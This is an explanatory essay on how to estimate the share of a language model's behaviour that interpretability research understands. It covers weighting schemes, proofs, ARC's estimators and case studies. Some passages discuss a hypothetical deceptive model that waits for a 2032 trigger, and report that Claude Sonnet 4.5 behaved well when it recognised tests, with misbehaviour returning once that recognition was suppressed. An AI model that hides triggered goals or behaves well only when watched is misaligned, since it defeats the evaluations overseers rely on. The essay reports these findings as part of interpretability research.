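# Estimating How Much of a Language Model's Behaviour Is Mechanistically Understood

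## The fraction to be estimated and the terms it needs

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains what a neural network does in terms of its internal parts. Researchers in the field now mainly study large language models, the networks behind chatbots. Engineers design the layout of such a model, but an automatic training process sets its billions of internal numbers, and nobody writes down the procedures that result. Researchers work out those procedures afterwards, usually one at a time, such as how a model adds two numbers or repeats a name from earlier in the text. They have explained many procedures, but they disagree widely about what share of the whole model these make up.

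Two of those answers appeared in October 2026. Nick Cammarata, who works at the AI startup Goodfire, estimated in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that about 90% of the "neuron poles" in one model, Qwen3-32B, have one main job. A neuron pole is, roughly, half of one of the model's smallest computing units. Jacob Hilton, vice-president of research at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), was much more pessimistic. Hilton put the understood share of the best models' inner workings at less than 0.01%, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarised a story in MIT Technology Review. ARC builds techniques for finding mechanistic explanations of neural networks and wants to use them to detect and fix misaligned behaviour, according to the post *Returning to ARC*.

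These figures differ by a factor of at least 9,000, but Cammarata counted neuron poles in a single model, while Hilton spoke of the inner workings of the best models in general. Comparing the two requires defining some terms and one formula.

### What goes on inside a language model

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Its one basic operation is next-token prediction, which takes a sequence of tokens and gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. To produce a reply, a program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again.

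Researchers grade the predictions by their loss. If the model gave probability p to the token that came next, the penalty is −ln p, which is 0.69 for p = 0.5, 4.6 for p = 0.01 and 0 for p = 1. The loss is the average penalty over a large body of text, and lower is better. A loss of 2.0 means little on its own, so it helps to compare it with another predictor's loss. One choice is a word-frequency baseline, which ignores context and always gives "the" the same probability, equal to its share of all tokens. The baseline's loss minus the model's loss is the model's gain, and everything the model has learned about context contributes to it.

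The model turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to them. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. Each layer contains attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention heads move information between positions in the text, so the vector at "she" can take in information from a name ten words earlier. The MLP works on one position at a time, and its hidden units are the neurons.

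A neuron reads the vector at its position, computes a single number from it, called the activation, and adds its own fixed output vector, multiplied by that number, to the residual stream. In many current models the activation is itself a product of two factors. One factor, the gate, is close to zero on most inputs, so the neuron usually adds almost nothing. When the gate opens, the other factor can be positive or negative, so the neuron adds either a positive or a negative multiple of its output vector. The two signs can have quite different effects, which is why Cammarata counts them separately as poles. Sometimes only one pole is active. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that pushes the model towards the token "John", both in a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in one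 about the author of the fourth Gospel. Its gate opens only for negative activations, so the positive pole is idle. An auditor must decide whether to count an idle pole as understood, count it as not understood, or leave it out, and the choice slightly changes the percentage of the model that counts as understood.

Many neurons seem to do more than one thing, which would make them inconvenient as a parts list. A famous example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an older image-recognition model, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. For years the leading explanation was superposition, which relies on the geometry of high-dimensional spaces. A space of a thousand dimensions has room for only a thousand directions at exact right angles, but for vastly more that are nearly at right angles. A network with too few neurons could therefore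 represent each concept as its own direction, spread across many neurons, with slight interference between concepts. Each neuron would then help represent many unrelated concepts. Cammarata, who helped to establish this explanation, now rejects it. According to *Media Monitor*'s account of the essay, the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape that cat faces and cars share.

The disagreement affects any estimate of the understood share because the two sides count different things as parts. If superposition is right, the natural parts are features, which are patterns of activation, usually directions in the vector space, that each represent one concept the model uses. Researchers can't identify features from the model's architecture, so they train a second network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to find them. It takes an activation vector x, computes a much longer list f = ReLU(Wx + b), where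 ReLU turns every negative entry into zero, and uses that list to rebuild an approximation x̂ = Df + c. Training adjusts W, b, D and c to keep the squared error ‖x − x̂‖² small while penalising activity in f, so that only a few entries are above zero on any one input. Each column of D is then a direction, and a candidate feature. The researcher sets the length of f beforehand, so the number of features counted in a model depends partly on that choice, which makes it an awkward denominator for the understood share.

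Explanations of behaviour usually involve several parts of a model at once. A circuit is a set of components, and the connections among them, that together carry out one behaviour. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* reports that, in models trained specially to be readable, some simple behaviours have small circuits that are both understandable and sufficient, meaning that they can produce the behaviour without the rest of the network.

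Researchers test whether part of a model matters by ablating it. They set its contribution to zero, to its average, or to its value on some other input, and measure how the output or the loss changes. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) kept the most strongly active neurons in each layer of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on each token and zeroed the others. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few chosen blocks of neurons and leaves the other blocks unused, except for one block that is always on, which they left intact. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports that keeping only the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen blocks, about 7.8%, raised the loss by only 2.9%.

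### The understood share as a weighted average

With these terms the quantity is easy to write down. List the units that make up the whole and number them i = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Give unit i a weight wᵢ for how much it counts and a score eᵢ, from 0 to 1, for how well existing explanations account for it. The understood share is

U = Σ wᵢeᵢ / Σ wᵢ

where Σ means the sum over all the units on the list. The bottom of the fraction is the denominator, and it includes units that nobody has ever looked at. Those have eᵢ = 0, unless somebody finds a reason to think otherwise.

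Nearly all the difficulty is in filling in the formula. A percentage could mean almost anything if the list, the weights and the test for eᵢ are not stated, and such percentages are common.

Two auditors could give the same component very different scores eᵢ, even before the question of what makes a good explanation arises. For the neuron that adds "John", the automatic description of when it activates does not mention John, according to Shone and Dunlap. An auditor who compared that description with what the neuron adds to the output would score it near zero, while one who looked at the output directly would find the neuron perfectly readable.

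### What to list

The prompt is an obvious unit because users interact with a model one prompt at a time. U is then the share of prompts for which somebody can explain the response. No list of all prompts exists, so a researcher has to sample from a source such as chat logs, textbooks or computer code. This source, called the sampling frame, determines which prompts the estimate applies to. A single prompt can also set off dozens of separate computations, and an explanation may cover only two or three of them.

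Using individual tokens as the unit helps with that, since each prediction is one run of the model and has its own penalty. But it skews the estimate in a different way, because many tokens in ordinary text are commas, articles and the second halves of long words, and a method that handled little else would still do well.

Neurons are easy to sample because the architecture lists them. A researcher can draw some at random and know exactly what the sample represents. But the list leaves out the attention heads. Someone who understood every neuron would still not know how information gets from one position to another, and might not know what the neurons do in combination. Parameters, the individual numbers that training adjusts, make a more complete list because they cover both attention heads and neurons. However, it is hard to say what would count as explaining one parameter, because a single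 entry in a matrix of millions seldom means anything apart from its neighbours. In practice, a researcher would have to explain a whole component and then count all its parameters as explained.

Features are closer to what people mean by understanding, but the list of features depends on the autoencoder. A bigger dictionary has more entries, so the same set of understood concepts makes up a smaller share of it. More seriously, the list omits whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time into a single layer of a language model usually reduced its predictions to the level of a model trained with less than a tenth or even a hundredth of the computing power. A team could therefore have explained every feature in such a dictionary and still left much of the model's performance unexplained.

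Most case studies explain behaviours, such as translating, adding or closing a quotation. Behaviours are also the units with the least definite boundaries. Arithmetic might be one behaviour or two hundred, depending on who is counting, and no procedure exists for listing the behaviours that nobody has noticed.

Another option, which needs no list of parts, is to treat the model's total gain over a baseline as the whole. U is then the part of that gain that the explained machinery produces, and both are measured in units of loss. This measure covers attention heads and neurons together, and a part that does nothing for prediction adds nothing to the score. But equal steps in loss are not equally hard to achieve. Bushnaq points out that a rise from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0. In both cases the typical probability on the correct token is multiplied by about 0.61, but a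 model needs far more training to get from 2.0 down to 1.5 than from 5.0 down to 4.5. An explanation can therefore account for most of the gain in loss while missing most of the features. On Bushnaq's reasoning, an autoencoder that captured only half of a model's features, or only a tenth of them, might raise the loss by no more than a small fraction of a unit.

Bushnaq's remedy is to convert the damage into the amount of computing power a model would need in training to reach the loss that the explanation achieves. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind agreed with the complaint but replied that the right conversion curve is usually hard to find. So people often can't use the better scale and report the raw loss instead.

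### How much each unit should count

A claim that "x% of neurons" have some property gives every neuron the same weight. This is the simplest choice, but it means a neuron that fires on one rare surname counts as much as one that is active in every sentence.

Weighting by frequency removes this problem. If wᵢ is the number of tokens on which unit i is used, commonly used units dominate the total, as they dominate the text. A researcher can estimate the weighted share without knowing all the weights by drawing units at random, with probability proportional to weight, and taking the plain average of their scores. Unit i is drawn with probability wᵢ/Σw, so the expected score of a single draw is Σ(wᵢ/Σw)eᵢ, which is U. One way to draw units like this is to pick random tokens from a body of text and identify which unit was used on each. The weights then depend on the chosen text, so a model that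 mostly writes code gets different weights from one that mostly answers medical questions.

A neuron can be active without making much difference to the output, as the ablation by Tigges and colleagues shows. Zeroing about 92% of the neurons in the chosen blocks raised the loss by only 2.9%, so most neurons have very little causal weight on any given token. Which neurons these are changes from token to token, so the result does not justify ignoring a fixed 92% of them. Causal weights also change with model size. inneratom-ai ran the same kind of test on 23 open models, allowing the loss to rise by at most 2.9% in each, and found that the necessary share of neurons per token falls as models grow, from 37.9% to 21.5% in the Gemma 3 family. Yet the largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest. A report that gives only U will show the improvement in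 the percentage but not the increase in the number of neurons to explain.

A deeper problem with causal weights is that they do not add up to the components' combined effect. Suppose two components can each supply the same fact. Removing either one leaves the other to supply it, so single ablations give each component, and therefore the pair, a weight of zero. Yet removing both makes the model get the fact wrong. Language models do behave somewhat like this. Shone and Dunlap found that it usually takes changes to many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025) describes a related puzzle from activation editing, in which researchers record the activations of some components on one prompt and insert them while the model processes another. Even after strong evidence that one part of a model stores a concept, changing a different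 part can sometimes alter the model's knowledge of it. The Shapley value, from game theory, splits the credit fairly by averaging a component's effect over every order in which one could remove the components. It would give each of the two components in the example half the credit. With thousands of components there are far too many orders to test, so researchers can at best approximate it.

Finally, units can be weighted by how much depends on them. In *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) gives the example of a deceptive model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. The machinery that recognises the date would have no visible effect in any test before then. Its weight by frequency would be zero, and ablating it on present-day text would not change the loss. Yet it may matter more than all the other units combined to someone deciding whether to trust the model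 with something important. Hilton adds that such failures can become much more likely when the inputs change, so their rarity in testing is little reassurance. However, someone has to assign these weights, and the machinery that most deserves a heavy weight may not have been found yet.

### One invented model and its several scores

Suppose a small model contains 100 mechanisms, where a mechanism is any self-contained procedure the model runs. Researchers understand 3 of them completely and the other 97 not at all, so eᵢ is 1 for 3 mechanisms and 0 for the rest. Exactly one mechanism handles each token. The word-frequency baseline has a loss of 7.0 and the model has a loss of 2.0, a gain of 5.0 per token. The 3 understood mechanisms handle commas, articles and similar minor tokens, which make up 45% of tokens and account for 0.5 of the 5.0 gain.

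| What each mechanism's weight is | Understood part | Whole | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same for all | 3 mechanisms | 100 mechanisms | 3% |
| Tokens it handles | 45 of every 100 | 100 | 45% |
| Gain it supplies over the baseline | 0.5 | 5.0 | 10% |

The knowledge is the same in every row. The mechanisms handle 45 of every 100 tokens but supply only a tenth of the gain, because those tokens are easy to predict. Over 100 tokens, the model saves 500 units of penalty compared with the baseline. The 45 easy tokens account for 50 of those units, about 1.1 each, because commas and articles are common and the baseline already predicts them fairly well. The other 55 tokens account for 450 units, about 8.2 each, because they are rarer words, for which knowing the context helps most.

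Which row to quote depends on what one wants to know. For a user, the 45% measures how often the next token comes from mechanisms that somebody understands. The 10% is a better guide to how much of the model's skill has been explained. The 3% is useful to a laboratory planning its work, because it means that 97 mechanisms remain to be explained, though it doesn't measure how hard they are. If one of those 97 were the date detector from Hilton's example, a safety auditor might give it almost all the weight and report a figure near zero.

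The table also depends on where one mechanism stops and the next begins. If a second team counts one of the unexplained mechanisms as 1,000 small ones, the list grows to 1,099 entries and the equal-weight score drops from 3% to 0.27%, although no understanding has been lost. If the team instead splits one of the understood mechanisms into 1,000, the score rises to 1,002 out of 1,099, or 91%. The scores by tokens and by gain don't change in either case, because the fragments share the tokens and gain of the original mechanism. This is a strong argument for weights that stay the same in total when a mechanism is split, and a reason to be wary of any equal-weight percentage whose units depend on how a researcher chose to divide the model.

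The estimate depends as much on the judge's standard as on the weights. If a stricter judge gives each of the 3 explanations a score of 0.5, because they predict what the mechanism does only in typical cases, every estimate in the table halves, to 1.5%, 22.5% and 5%. A judge who requires complete numerical prediction might score all three at zero, and the estimate would then be zero whatever the weights.

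### The two October figures in these terms

Cammarata's figure fits the formula. Its units are the neuron poles of one model, all weighted equally, and a pole scores 1 if it has one main function, even if it also has minor related ones. The units don't include attention heads or the way neurons act together. According to *Media Monitor*, Cammarata acknowledges that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

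Hilton's figure is harder to interpret. *Media Monitor* reports Hilton's complaint that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field, but it doesn't give a unit for the percentage, any weights or a test for what counts as understanding. "Inner workings" could mean neurons, circuits, parameters or all of them together. "Less than 0.01%" may be a calculation or just a way of saying "almost nothing".

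The research at Hilton's organisation does show how demanding a standard of understanding could be. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, Winer (2026) describes how ARC hopes to align a powerful AI. Researchers would watch the model during training, detect structure as it forms, and use that structure to improve an estimator, a procedure that calculates how the model behaves from its mechanism. Given a description of the inputs, the estimator would estimate a quantity such as the probability of catastrophic failure, possibly without a single example of such a failure. The developers would then train the model to reduce that quantity. Winer writes in a personal capacity and is not explaining Hilton's percentage, but anyone with this goal would consider little in a model to be understood.

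Cammarata describes a neuron in Qwen3-32B that responds to the *Titanic* and, more weakly, to sea voyages in general, steam engines and other technology of the period. This description is clear and quite informative about what activates the neuron, which counts as having one main function. But it is nearly useless for calculating how often the model will do something disastrous, because it leaves out how thousands of neurons affect one another's inputs as the model produces an answer. The same pole of the neuron could therefore score 1 on Cammarata's test and nearly 0 on a test taken from Winer's pipeline.

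So both figures could be true of the same network. In a model with three million neuron poles, an auditor might find 2.7 million (90%) with one main job and fewer than 300 (0.01%) whose part in a rare failure anyone could calculate.

Even with the arithmetic settled, people disagree about how useful the 2.7 million neurons are. Cammarata believes that neurons with a single job let researchers study the network without first untangling it, and that this greatly improves the outlook for the whole field. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch and said that it does not make the underlying problems any easier, *Media Monitor* reports. If Cammarata is right, a high share on the lenient test should lead fairly soon to a rising share on stricter ones, whereas on Potts's view the 90% could climb to 100% with hardly any change in the stricter figures.

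## What counts as understanding a mechanism

The score eᵢ records how well existing explanations account for unit i. Researchers apply at least five standards when they give such a score, listed here from the least demanding to the most:

1. Location: the researcher knows which parts of the network produce a behaviour.
2. Description: the researcher can say in words what those parts do.
3. Prediction: somebody who has only the description can predict what the parts will do on new inputs.
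4. Intervention: the description also predicts what happens when a researcher changes the parts' activations by hand.
5. Calculation: the explanation is exact enough to prove a bound on the network's performance, or to estimate it, more cheaply than by running the network on input after input.

Cammarata's test is close to description, while ARC's research aims at calculation.

A very small network helps illustrate all five. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each transformer had one attention head and no MLP. How much the head attends to a number depends partly on the number itself and partly on its position in the list. Deleting the position part left the average accuracy at about 99.9%, so the mechanism must be located in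 the part that depends on the number. The description is that the head attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Attention grows by a factor of about 3.4 each time a number goes up by one.

This description predicts the output for lists that nobody has tried. It also predicts some of the mistakes. The copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, so the model should be less accurate when all four numbers are that small. Finally, the description predicts that forcing the head to attend to the smallest number would make the model output that number.

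Location is a weaker standard than it sounds, because different circuits can pass the same test. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example in which the input X is 0 or 1, two internal units A and B each copy X, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. Researchers often test a proposed circuit by ablating everything outside it and checking whether the behaviour remains. Here, A alone, B alone and the pair all score perfectly. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't settle the choice, because A and B tie. But if a researcher forces A to 1 while X is 0, the network outputs 1, whereas the explanation "only B matters" predicts 0. The same intervention on B rules out A alone, leaving only the circuit with both units.

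Most automatic scores for neuron descriptions measure only whether a reader of the description can predict when the neuron will fire. They can therefore leave out a neuron's effect on the output, such as what the "John" neuron adds to it.

### Proofs as a test of an explanation

Gross and colleagues made the highest standard measurable. The simplest way to prove that one of their models is accurate is to run it on all 64⁴ lists, about 16.8 million, and count the correct answers. This requires no understanding of the model, but it takes a lot of computation. A researcher who knows how the model works can check far fewer cases and deduce the rest, so a better explanation should allow a shorter proof.

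Their "cubic" proof uses the facts that position hardly matters to the models and that the computation splits into separate paths, which can be checked separately. Because of a mathematical property of single attention layers, the model then gets a list right if it gets certain related lists right, each with at most three distinct numbers. The "sub-cubic" proofs also use the description of the head. Since the head attends steadily more to larger numbers, a proof can treat all sufficiently small numbers as one group and assume that the worst of them is present.

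| Proof | Operations needed | Accuracy guaranteed | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic, without one algebraic trick | 2²¹ | 34.9% | 2¹³ |

The guarantees are averages over the 151 models. Unexplained dimensions are the numbers someone would still have to find by observation if the proof's assumptions about the model's structure were right. The cubic proof needs about four million times less computation than brute force, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies and found that the shorter ones generally left less of the model unexplained.

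The guarantees fall because a proof has to assume that the unexplained parts of the model take whatever values would most reduce its performance. An ordinary ablation instead sets them to zero or their average. Incomplete explanations are therefore penalised more here than under most other tests. At a fixed proof length, the guarantee was also tighter for models whose attention was closer to the simple pattern in the description, so the bound does reflect how faithful the explanation is.

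The guarantee also depends on how the proof is constructed. Adding up two quantities without assuming the worst about both at once raises it from 34.9% to 70.2%, with the same number of unexplained dimensions. The 70.2% therefore reflects both the explanation and the skill of whoever turned it into a proof, and is not the share of the model that is understood.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), recommend compact proofs for grading any mechanistic explanation, whatever method produced it, because a proof scores both accuracy and simplicity. But compact proofs are hard to scale to large models. When Gross and colleagues separately approximated each of the matrices that determine attention, the worst-case errors multiplied, and the resulting error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee worthless. Their network had one layer,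 while large language models have dozens. Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates that hold in typical cases, which is the approach of ARC, the funder of their project.

### Estimates that compete with sampling

The usual way to estimate how often a network does something is to run it on random inputs and count. With N inputs, the expected squared error of the average is σ²/N, where σ² is the variance of the output. Sampling works well for common behaviours but badly for rare ones, because a one-in-a-billion event will probably not appear in a million runs.

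ARC wants to calculate such quantities from the network's structure instead. *Competing with sampling* (Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the possible gain with a catastrophe that happens only if three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The catastrophe has a probability of 10⁻¹⁸, so seeing it by sampling alone would take around 10¹⁸ runs. A researcher who knows about the three conditions can estimate the probability of each separately and multiply the results, which takes about three million runs in total.

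Their matching sampling principle is a conjecture about when this is possible. It holds that for every network architecture there is an estimator that takes a network's weights and an explanation no longer than those weights. With the computing time of N runs of the network, the estimator must have a squared error no larger than that of averaging N samples. An explanation could satisfy this by containing the answer, so in the full version the estimator must answer a question chosen at random from a family too large for the explanation to list every answer. In June 2026, Winer stated an average-case form, in which the estimator has to match sampling on average over random networks of a given architecture.

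The estimator must also be "mechanistic", a term ARC has not formally defined. Winer's working rule is never to assume that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour, in the whole model or any part of it. Suppose a structural argument gives a rough estimate of a network's average output, and the network then outputs 1 on each of 100 test inputs. Someone who trusts samples would now estimate the average at 1. A mechanistic estimator would correct the estimate for those 100 inputs and change the rest only in response to a structural argument. This would be a strange way to treat evidence in most situations, but it makes sense if the concern is that a model may behave well only when observed.

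Researchers have tried such estimates on these networks:

| Network | Weights | Structural estimate compared with sampling |
|---|---|---|
| MLP with 4 hidden layers of 256 neurons | Random | Better, sometimes at under 1/100 of the cost |
| Deeper MLPs | Random | The methods break down as depth grows |
| Recurrent network, 10 parameters | Trained | Much better |
| Recurrent network, 32 parameters | Trained | About equal |
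| Recurrent network, 432 parameters | Trained | No adequate estimate |
| Transformers with 1 to 4 layers, rare outputs | Trained | Better than plain sampling, worse than the best methods that ignore the model's internals |

The strongest result is in ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026). Its algorithm carries summary statistics, such as means, variances and correlations among several neurons, from one layer to the next, without running the network on any inputs. It beat sampling at compute budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, measured in arithmetic operations, but often took longer to run because ARC had not optimised the code. It did even better on rare events, sometimes estimating probabilities to within 30% for events 100 times too rare for sampling to measure with similar compute.

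The method relies on the weights being random. Training can make complicated correlations among neurons important, and the algorithm drops most of them. Depth is a problem even without training, according to AIcrowd's description of a contest it ran with ARC to find better methods. The contest's second phase, which used random networks 16 layers deep and 1,024 neurons wide, closed to submissions in October 2026.

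The trained recurrent networks come from ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026). A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and updates the same few neurons at each step. ARC trained these to find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. The ten-parameter version reads only two numbers and has an error rate of about 1 in 13,000. ARC calculated this rate from the weights in a handful of operations, whereas estimating it by sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs.

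ARC also has a criterion for full understanding, called surprise accounting. It adds up the bits of unexplained coincidence an explanation relies on and compares the total with the bits of selection that training applied to the weights. For the ten-parameter network, the signs and rough sizes of the weights accounted for 14 bits, four comparisons for 4 more, and one near-equality that had to hold in two places for 22. The total of 40 bits is plausibly about as much selection as training applied, so nothing remains to explain.

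The 432-parameter network has 16 hidden neurons and reads ten numbers. ARC worked out what five of the neurons compute. One, for example, holds roughly the largest number so far. ARC used this to build a network by hand that is 99% accurate, compared with 95.3% for the trained one. ARC still says it has failed to fully understand the trained network, because most of the other 11 neurons are densely connected and the small errors in the descriptions add up. It would count an estimate that merely matched sampling on this network as a major breakthrough. Many papers would present the same results as a success, and an auditor who accepted descriptions and counted neurons would report that 5 of the 16, or 31%, are understood.

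Neyman and colleagues expect that the explanation of a large network could be as long as the network itself and just as incomprehensible to people, because it is meant for a program to read. A network could then meet the standard of calculation even if nobody could describe in words what any part of it does. Whether such an explanation counts as understanding depends on the purpose. It would be good enough for estimating the risk of a catastrophe but of little use to a scientist who wanted to know how the model translates French.

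### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and ran a standard analysis, which found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The researchers had made many comparisons without correcting for the chance that some would show a pattern by luck.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes the equivalent for neural networks. In one experiment, researchers trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's activations, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones using BERT, an older language model from Google. The probes did far better than guessing at every layer. The researchers also trained probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights, and no layer of the real model was statistically distinguishable from the copies.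 The probes' accuracy therefore does not by itself show that BERT had learned to represent sentiment.

The probes on random copies detect real information about sentiment, because words like "awful" are already informative and some information about which words a review contains survives the random layers. But the experiment undermines the claim that training taught BERT to compute sentiment. The same test on parts of speech was more encouraging. Probes on the middle layers clearly outperformed those on the random copies, although by a much smaller margin than they outperformed guessing. According to the paper's review of earlier work, other researchers have found apparently interpretable SAE features in random transformers, and methods for finding circuits have also produced explanations of random networks.

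The remedy is a null model, a control on which a sound method should find nothing. A fully random network is the best-known kind, but different controls rule out different mistakes:

- Randomising the layers while keeping the trained token vectors shows how much of a result was already in the vocabulary.
- Randomising a single block of layers shows whether the result depends on that block.
- Rotating the activations at random shows whether the individual neurons matter or only the space they span.
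- Shuffling the labels shows what the method finds when there is no relationship to find.

To turn this into a test, a researcher applies the same method to B null models and counts how many score at least as well as the real network. The p-value is that count plus 1, divided by B + 1. For example, if the null models are 100 random copies of the network and 3 of them score at least as well, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. With 20 copies, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, just under the usual threshold of 0.05, so the test need not take much compute.

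A low p-value shows only that there is more in the network than in the control. To estimate the share of a model's behaviour that is understood, one also needs to know how many of the accepted explanations are wrong.

### Correcting for a lenient grader

Suppose a grader, human or AI, looks at a large number of explanations and accepts 40% of them. Graders make mistakes in both directions. Let t be the true share of right explanations, s the rate at which the grader accepts right ones, and f the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. The share it accepts is a = ts + (1 − t)f. Solving for t gives

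true share = (apparent share − false acceptance rate) / (true acceptance rate − false acceptance rate)

or t = (a − f)/(s − f). Epidemiologists use the same correction to work out how common a disease is from an imperfect test. If the grader accepts 90% of right explanations and 25% of wrong ones, the true share is (0.40 − 0.25)/(0.90 − 0.25), or about 23%. Out of 1,000 explanations, about 231 are right and 769 wrong. The grader accepts 208 of the right ones and 192 of the wrong ones, so nearly half of what it accepts is wrong.

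The corrected share is sensitive to the false acceptance rate, f. It would be 29% if f were 20%, and 17% if f were 30%. If a researcher estimated f at 25% from only 100 wrong explanations, the estimate would have a standard error of about 4 percentage points. That alone would give the corrected share a standard error of about 5 points, which grading more explanations in the main sample would not reduce.

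The problem is much worse when the share of correct explanations is very small. Suppose that 0.01% of explanations are right, in the spirit of Hilton's figure, and that a careful grader accepts 1% of the wrong ones. The grader will accept about 1% of all explanations, a hundred times the true share. Almost all of those will be wrong, so no ordinary grader could tell a true share of 0.01% from zero.

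Measuring f requires explanations that are known to be wrong, such as explanations of a random network or explanations swapped between neurons. Both may be too easy to reject, because the wrong explanations that matter in practice are ones that somebody found convincing. These controls therefore probably underestimate f and overestimate the corrected share.

A better approach is to use a demanding standard to calibrate one that is easier to apply. A team could have an AI grader judge 10,000 descriptions by reading them, then test a random sample of a few hundred by intervention. If "right" means passing the intervention test, the sample provides both s and f, and the formula converts the grader's score into an estimate of the score that intervention would give for all 10,000. The sample has to be random because a grader may be more lenient about obscure neurons than about the kind that appear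 in papers.

### Whether to aim for the whole

Google DeepMind's interpretability team has largely stopped trying to explain whole networks. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), the team says that near-complete reverse engineering still looks far out of reach and that researchers should instead measure their progress on concrete tasks. Part of the reason was its work on sparse autoencoders. The team spent much of 2024 on them and reduced their approximation error, but could not say what a smaller but nonzero error allowed anyone to do. The same objection applies to "loss recovered", a common measure of how much of a model's performance an explanation preserves.

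The team's main example comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0% because the model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well when it did. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic found a direction in the activations that corresponded to this recognition and subtracted it, and the rate rose to about 8%. By any of the standards above, the understood share of the model had hardly changed, but the researchers had learned something very important for deciding whether to trust it. Sparse autoencoders, on which the field had spent much effort, did no better than the simple direction.

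The DeepMind team does not reject understanding as an aim. Among other tasks, it recommends an experiment in which some researchers train a hidden goal into a model and others try to find it. This task has a clear right answer, unlike estimating the understood share.

Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defends the older aim of full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Gao compares pragmatic methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, and full understanding to using a proper debugger, which often reveals that several assumptions were wrong at once. An alignment method that works for unknown reasons may also stop working without warning when models change.

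Gao is harsher than the DeepMind team on measurement, saying that every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strongest tests researchers can devise, so they use weaker ones. Gao sees this as good news because it leaves a lot of room for measurable progress, and cites some progress already made. In 2022, researchers needed more than two dozen whole attention heads to explain one simple behaviour in a small model. OpenAI's specially trained sparse models perform tasks of similar complexity with about half a dozen neurons and attention channels, where a channel is a small part of a head. But Gao concedes that neurons picked at random from those models are not nearly as interpretable as the ones in the published circuits, which is important when estimating how much of a model's behaviour is understood.

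A commenter on Gao's post raises what seems to be the most serious objection. To answer a question about a model with certainty, a person has to rule out hidden structure elsewhere in the model that would overturn the answer, which requires knowing more about the whole model than anyone can hold in mind. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* also doubts that anyone could explain a terabyte-sized model briefly enough for people to grasp. ARC's approach avoids this objection by having a program read the explanation, but the largest trained network that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters.

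*The pragmatic interpretability trap* (2026) criticises the pragmatic approach. It warns that if interpretability research has to beat methods that ignore a model's internals, the work that survives will be whatever improved the metric, whether or not it produced any understanding.

The DeepMind team has a strong case about what to work on next, since it can point to results and nobody has come close to explaining a whole language model. But the Claude example shows why it is worth knowing how much of a model's behaviour is understood. Subtracting the direction only partly removed the model's awareness of being tested, so the true rate of misaligned behaviour could be higher than 8%. Researchers can show that a model has a hidden goal with a single discovery, but to show from its internals that it has none, they would have to understand every part of the model where one could be.

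## Why a tally of successful case studies does not give the fraction

Counting the published explanations of language model behaviours gives a misleading estimate of the share that is understood. Researchers mostly choose behaviours that look explainable, and they have no agreed way to tell where one mechanism stops and the next begins. Both problems appear in one of the field's best-known case studies.

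### How GPT-2 small picks a name

GPT-2 small is an early OpenAI language model with 12 layers and 144 attention heads. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) explained how it completes a sentence that begins "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). GPT-2 small assigns a higher probability to the right name than to the other one 99.3% of the time.

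The explanation is a procedure with three steps: find all the names so far, discard any that occur twice, and output the one that remains. Different groups of attention heads carry out the steps. At the second "John", some heads attend to the first "John" and pass on its position. At the end of the sentence, other heads use that position to make the "name mover" heads attend less to "John". The name movers then attend mostly to "Mary" and copy it into the prediction. Including several supporting groups, the circuit has 26 heads. Each matters only at certain positions in the sentence, so the circuit includes only 1.1% of all head-position pairs.

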